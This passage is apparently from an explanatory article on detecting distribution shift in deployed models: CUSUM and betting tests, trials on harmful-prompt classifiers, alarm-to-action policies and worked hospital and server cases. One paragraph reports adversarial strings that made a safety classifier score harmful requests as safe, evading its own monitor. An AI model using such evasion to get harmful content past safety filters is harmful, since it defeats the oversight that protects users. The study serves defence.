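CUSUM detects small, lasting shifts about three times as quickly as the one-day rule, which is slightly quicker for large jumps. These are averages, and a chart with h = 4 still has an 8–9% chance of a false alarm in the first month. An operator who runs 20 such charts should expect a false alarm about every 17 days. Raising h to 7 reduces false alarms across the 20 charts to about one a year, but detecting a shift of one standard deviation then takes 14 days instead of eight.

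The rule depends heavily on an accurate estimate of the normal mean. If the estimate is too low by a quarter of a standard deviation, the average time to a false alarm falls from 338 days to 77. An error of that size is typical when the estimate comes from 16 days of data.

Leong compared CUSUM with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor in a simulation where a constant share of the traffic came from a shifted source. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor, which used the latest 100 prompts, needed a share of at least 20% to detect the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM reached that detection rate with a share of 4%, after about 930 prompts. However, CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was close to 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

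### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing ever changes. A betting test limits the chance that this happens at all.

An operator can set the alarm by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each patient the pneumonia classifier sees. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1.63 if the classifier flags the patient and by 0.902 if it doesn't. At the normal flagging rate of 13.5%, the average multiplier is 0.135 × 1.63 + 0.865 × 0.902 = 1, so the game is fair. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check after every patient, raise the alarm at $20 and keep the total false-alarm risk to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

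In general, the money changes by a factor of

1 + λ × (x − μ₀)

where x is the new observation, μ₀ is its normal mean and λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing x. In this example x is 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for any other, and λ is 0.73. If the flagged share rises to 22%, the money grows by about 2.7% per patient and typically reaches $20 after about 110 patients.

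A late change takes much longer to detect. Over 1,000 normal patients, the gambler would typically lose so much that getting back to $1 would take almost 900 patients at the higher rate. Leong's version avoids this by starting a new test at every prompt and keeping the latest 50, each with an alarm threshold of $1,000. It raised false alarms in 0–1% of test streams, but its mathematical guarantee covers only 50 prompts.

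The guarantee also assumes that the operator knows the normal mean. In Leong's simulations, estimating the mean from 500 scores raised the false-alarm rate from at most 0.8% to as much as 4.5%. The betting test was also slower than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov monitor when both had the same reference data, needing an average of 35.7 prompts to detect an abrupt shift, compared with 27.5.

A betting test on outputs can still go off for a harmless shift. If labels are available, the operator can bet on errors instead. Suppose an error rate of 10% is tolerable. If the gambler's money doubles after each wrong prediction and is multiplied by 0.889 after each correct one, the bet is fair at a 10% error rate and loses money on average at any lower rate. A new kind of patient then has no effect unless the classifier makes more mistakes. At an error rate of 20%, the alarm would typically go off after about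 67 labeled cases.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) cites several tests for harmful shifts. One by Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tracks the observed losses of a deployed model. A later version by Amoukou and colleagues (2024) needs no new labels, because a second model estimates which predictions are likely to be wrong. This version is only as good as those estimates, which could miss a new kind of mistake. WATCH, by Prinster and colleagues (2025), raises alarms that stay valid at any time and adapts to harmless shifts.

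### Trials of alarm rules

Leong tested alarms on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts: two small fine-tuned models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each of the 800 runs had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a shifted source, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. The monitor applied a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the latest 100 or 200 scores. To set the threshold, Leong ran 50 streams without a shift, recorded the test's highest value in each and used the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

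Every shifted stream eventually raised an alarm, but 68 did so before the shift began, so the detection rate was 91.5%. Each run also had a paired stream with no shift, and 5.6% of these raised an alarm. In 86.8% of runs, the alarm came after the shift and the paired stream raised none. With the 100-score window, these alarms came about 40 prompts after the shift on average. False-alarm rates ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers.

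These figures probably overstate the monitor's performance. The streams used to set the thresholds overlapped with those used to check for false alarms. The shifted prompts were also mostly harmful, unlike the reference prompts, so even a perfectly working classifier's scores would have changed. The trial measured how well the monitor detected a change in scores, which can happen without a loss of accuracy.

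In a small experiment, 22 adversarial prompts contained strings of text that made one classifier score harmful requests as safe, so they looked like ordinary harmless traffic. The classifier's own monitor missed them in 38 of 40 streams. Comparing the classifier's scores with those of a second classifier worked better. In a larger set of 49 prompts that the first classifier passed as safe after the attack, disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37, and disagreement with another small classifier flagged 46.

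Sandoval and Topcu compared three monitors on conversations that Llama Guard 3 was screening. In each of 100 test streams, the share of items from a new category of harm rose steadily from zero to 30%. They also ran 90 streams without a shift. They set all the alarms to a nominal false-alarm allowance of 30%, which is high.

| Monitor | Shifted streams detected | New category's share at first alarm (median) | Alarms on unshifted streams |
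|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on scores | 100 of 100 | 13.4% | 0 of 90 |
| CUSUM on estimated correctness | 100 of 100 | 11.5% | 14 of 90 |
| Adapted confidence threshold | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | 90 of 90 |

The last monitor adapts average thresholded confidence, the accuracy estimate from Garg and colleagues, by counting predictions below a confidence threshold. The share below the threshold was 6.1% in the calibration data and 7.3% in the live traffic without a shift. Over 19,000 items, that difference amounts to about 228 extra low-confidence predictions, or seven standard deviations, so a rule that accumulates evidence was bound to react.

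The false alarms came mainly from poor calibration. The monitor raised 87 on the 90 unshifted streams when its limit was based on a single estimate of the normal rate, but only eight when Sandoval and Topcu tightened the allowance to 5% and set the limit by replaying calibration data. Their own CUSUM raised alarms only slightly earlier than the simpler test, and it requires access to the classifier's internal representations. The 90 streams were also reshuffled versions of one stream, so these results are weak evidence of how the monitors would cope with different kinds of normal traffic.

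In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They simulated 200 streams without a shift and set each alarm so that at most 5% of those streams triggered it. The table gives detection rates for Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, when every input after the change was shifted.

| Monitor | New subject | New classes | Different class mix | Altered options | False alarms |
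|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on maximum probability | 98% | 98% | 0% | 34% | 2% |
| CUSUM on entropy | 33% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on estimated risk | 97% | 100% | 0% | 31% | 3% |
| Chi-squared on predicted classes | 97% | 94% | 95% | 70% | 6% |

Only the chi-squared test detected a change in the class mix. The other methods missed it because each input still looked familiar and the model remained as confident as before. The change did not reduce accuracy, so the alarm was correct but did not indicate harm. Entropy did surprisingly badly, possibly because Saeed and colleagues divided it by its maximum, which grows with the number of options, and some of the new tasks had up to 77.

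On fresh streams without a shift, false-alarm rates across both sizes of Qwen3 ranged from 2% to 10%, against a target of 5%. Saeed and colleagues conclude that their simulated calibration was somewhat optimistic. But with only 50 fresh streams, a monitor with a true rate of 5% would show 10% or more about one time in ten, so chance could explain much of the excess.

### Connecting alarms to actions

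An alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic system that uses output statistics to decide how many recent inputs to label. The system then uses a random sample of labels to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate, and this bound stays valid under repeated checks. If the bound is below the tolerable rate, the system makes at most changes that need few resources, such as recalibration. Otherwise, it passes uncertain cases to people and prepares to restore an earlier model or retrain.

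They tested this on tissue images from a changing series of hospitals, with a tolerable error rate of 20%.

| Policy | Cost | Safety violations | Recovery time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Automatic actions without the error bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Automatic actions with the error bound | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

The first policy was bound to do badly because it never fixed anything. The comparison between the last two is more useful, and it suggests that checking labels before choosing an action is worth the extra cost. Lamaakal and colleagues assumed these costs, though, counting retraining as 12 units, restoring an earlier model as 1.5 and each label as 0.05.

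The upper bound on the error rate can exceed the limit because there are too few labels, even if the true rate is acceptable. If 10% of the sampled predictions are wrong, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) needs about 150 labels to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 20%. A bound that allows repeated checks needs more.

Retraining after every alarm is harder to justify. In *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, Shikhman (2026) retrained simple classifiers whenever a moving average showed an unusual change in the inputs. The "entropy" in the title measures this change, not the model's uncertainty. The table compares this approach with retraining at every step. Loss is the average negative log probability of the correct answer, so lower is better.

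| Data | Loss, retraining every step | Loss, retraining after alarms | Share of retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| Stock market | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

Neither stock-market model did better than always giving both answers a probability of 0.5, which has a loss of 0.693. Their similar losses therefore don't show whether the alarm works, even though it seems to save a great deal of work in the first three cases. On heartbeats, the loss more than doubled. Shikhman attributes this to changes in how the recordings related to their labels, which the input monitor could not detect.

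### An order of investigation

Most alarms will be false or harmless. If a monitor raises one false alarm a month and a real fault occurs once in two years, 24 of every 25 alarms are false. The first checks should therefore be cheap, and software can run them before anyone is called. A sensible order is:

1. **Repeat the fixed probes.** This takes minutes and shows whether to suspect the inputs first or the model and its servers. The operator should compare each probe with its own stored output, and repeat language model probes often enough to average out nondeterminism.
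2. **Check hashes and deployment logs.** This is worth doing even if the probes look normal, since a parameter change may affect only other inputs. The hashes should cover the weights, the preprocessing settings and the system prompt as the model receives it. The logs may show an approved update or a change in how the monitor records its data.
3. **Split the results by server and user group.** A local fault stands out more this way, and its location narrows down the cause.
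4. **Compare the inputs.** Useful things to compare include length, language, topic, missing fields and image quality. Some difference will nearly always turn up, so this works best once the operator knows which group to examine.
5. **Label a sample.** Only correct answers can show whether the shift has done harm. Labels are expensive, and the earlier steps show where to look for mistakes. The operator should also label a few random cases, because a sample drawn from suspicious ones can't give the overall error rate.
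6. **Roll back, repair or retrain.** The operator should restore the earlier version if the weights or software caused the problem, and repair the data supply if the inputs are faulty. Retraining makes sense when the world has changed. It comes last because it is slow, and retraining on faulty inputs could build the fault into the model.

If mistakes could cause serious harm, the operator should limit them before finding the cause, for example by sending uncertain cases to people. In Saeed and colleagues' trial, an alarm made the model stricter about which questions it answered. On a general-knowledge test, this cut the share of Qwen3-0.6B streams that exceeded the target error rate from 98% to 44%. But it raised the share from 20% to 38% on customer requests that included unfamiliar topics.

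An unexplained hash mismatch may mean tampering. The operator should save a copy of the altered file and the access logs before restoring the trusted version, because restoring first could destroy the evidence.

A repaired or retrained model also needs a test before it goes live. Saeed and colleagues accept an update only if it is significantly better on new labeled examples and loses no more than five points of accuracy on old ones. The test rejected every update trained on data without a shift. It also rejected useful ones, because gains of 2.5 to 7.5 points were not significant with only 80 examples.

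Sandoval and Topcu label 300 cases after an alarm, refit the small model that corrects the classifier's mistakes, and test it on 300 others. They fine-tune the classifier itself only if refitting with up to 1,200 labels doesn't bring performance back within five points of its earlier level. They didn't need to fine-tune in 79 of 100 simulated episodes. The benefit of refitting was less clear, since the share of harmful content the system caught rose in only 44 of those 79.

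### A classifier that flags too many patients

Suppose the pneumonia classifier's flagged share rises from 13.5% to 22% in a week with 1,000 patients. That is almost eight standard errors above normal, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The hospital reruns 500 stored scans, and every result matches its earlier one. The hashes also match, and the logs show no update to the classifier, so damage to the model now looks unlikely.

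Next, the hospital splits the results by site. The model still flags 13.5% of patients at two of the three equally busy sites, but it flags 39% at the third. Staff find that images from the third site have much higher contrast than before, and the site confirms that it changed its export settings on Monday.

There could still be a local outbreak. If the classifier is working normally, a flagged share of 39% means that 40% of the site's patients have pneumonia, and about 92% of the flagged patients would have it. If only 10% of the site's patients have pneumonia and the new settings are causing false positives, about 23% of the flagged patients would have it. Radiologists can tell these cases apart by checking ten randomly chosen flagged scans. If they conclude that there is an outbreak when at least six show pneumonia, and that the settings are at fault otherwise, the chance of a wrong conclusion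 is below 2% in either case.

They find pneumonia in two of the ten. The hospital sends that site's scans to radiologists until it restores the old settings. It also checks some unflagged scans, in case the higher contrast also hid real cases. Rolling back the classifier wouldn't help, because it hasn't changed. Retraining it on the high-contrast images would be a mistake if the site is about to stop producing them.

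The stored scans could not reveal this fault because they bypassed the export software. For future checks, the hospital should also send test images through the whole system, starting at the scanner.

### A language model with one faulty group of servers

Suppose a company runs an open-weight model on 16 equally sized groups of servers, and a CUSUM on the average logprob of the chosen tokens raises an alarm. The company sends ten fixed prompts through its normal router, 50 times each. About 6% of the 500 replies have first-token logprobs well outside their usual range, and the rest look normal.

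The weights and the system prompt match their stored hashes. The deployment log shows that one of the 16 server groups (6.25%) received new inference software two days earlier. Every probe sent directly to that group gives abnormal results, while probes sent to the other groups do not. The group's user requests are similar to those of the other groups in length and language, so the inputs don't explain the difference.

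The company still doesn't know whether the new software has made the answers worse. It runs 200 tasks with known answers on the updated group and on an unchanged one. The unchanged group gets 24 tasks right that the updated group gets wrong, and the reverse happens on eight. On the other 168, both groups are right or both are wrong. If the groups were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 0.7% of the time. The updated group gets 16 fewer tasks right, an estimated loss of eight percentage points, so the company restores the old software on that group. It then repeats the probes and the tasks to check that the problem has gone.

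A customer using a provider's model should repeat the probes, then go straight to running tasks with known answers, drawn from the work that matters most. If the results have got worse, the customer can send the provider the dates and examples, switch to a fixed model version if the provider offers one, or move to another provider after running the same tasks there.
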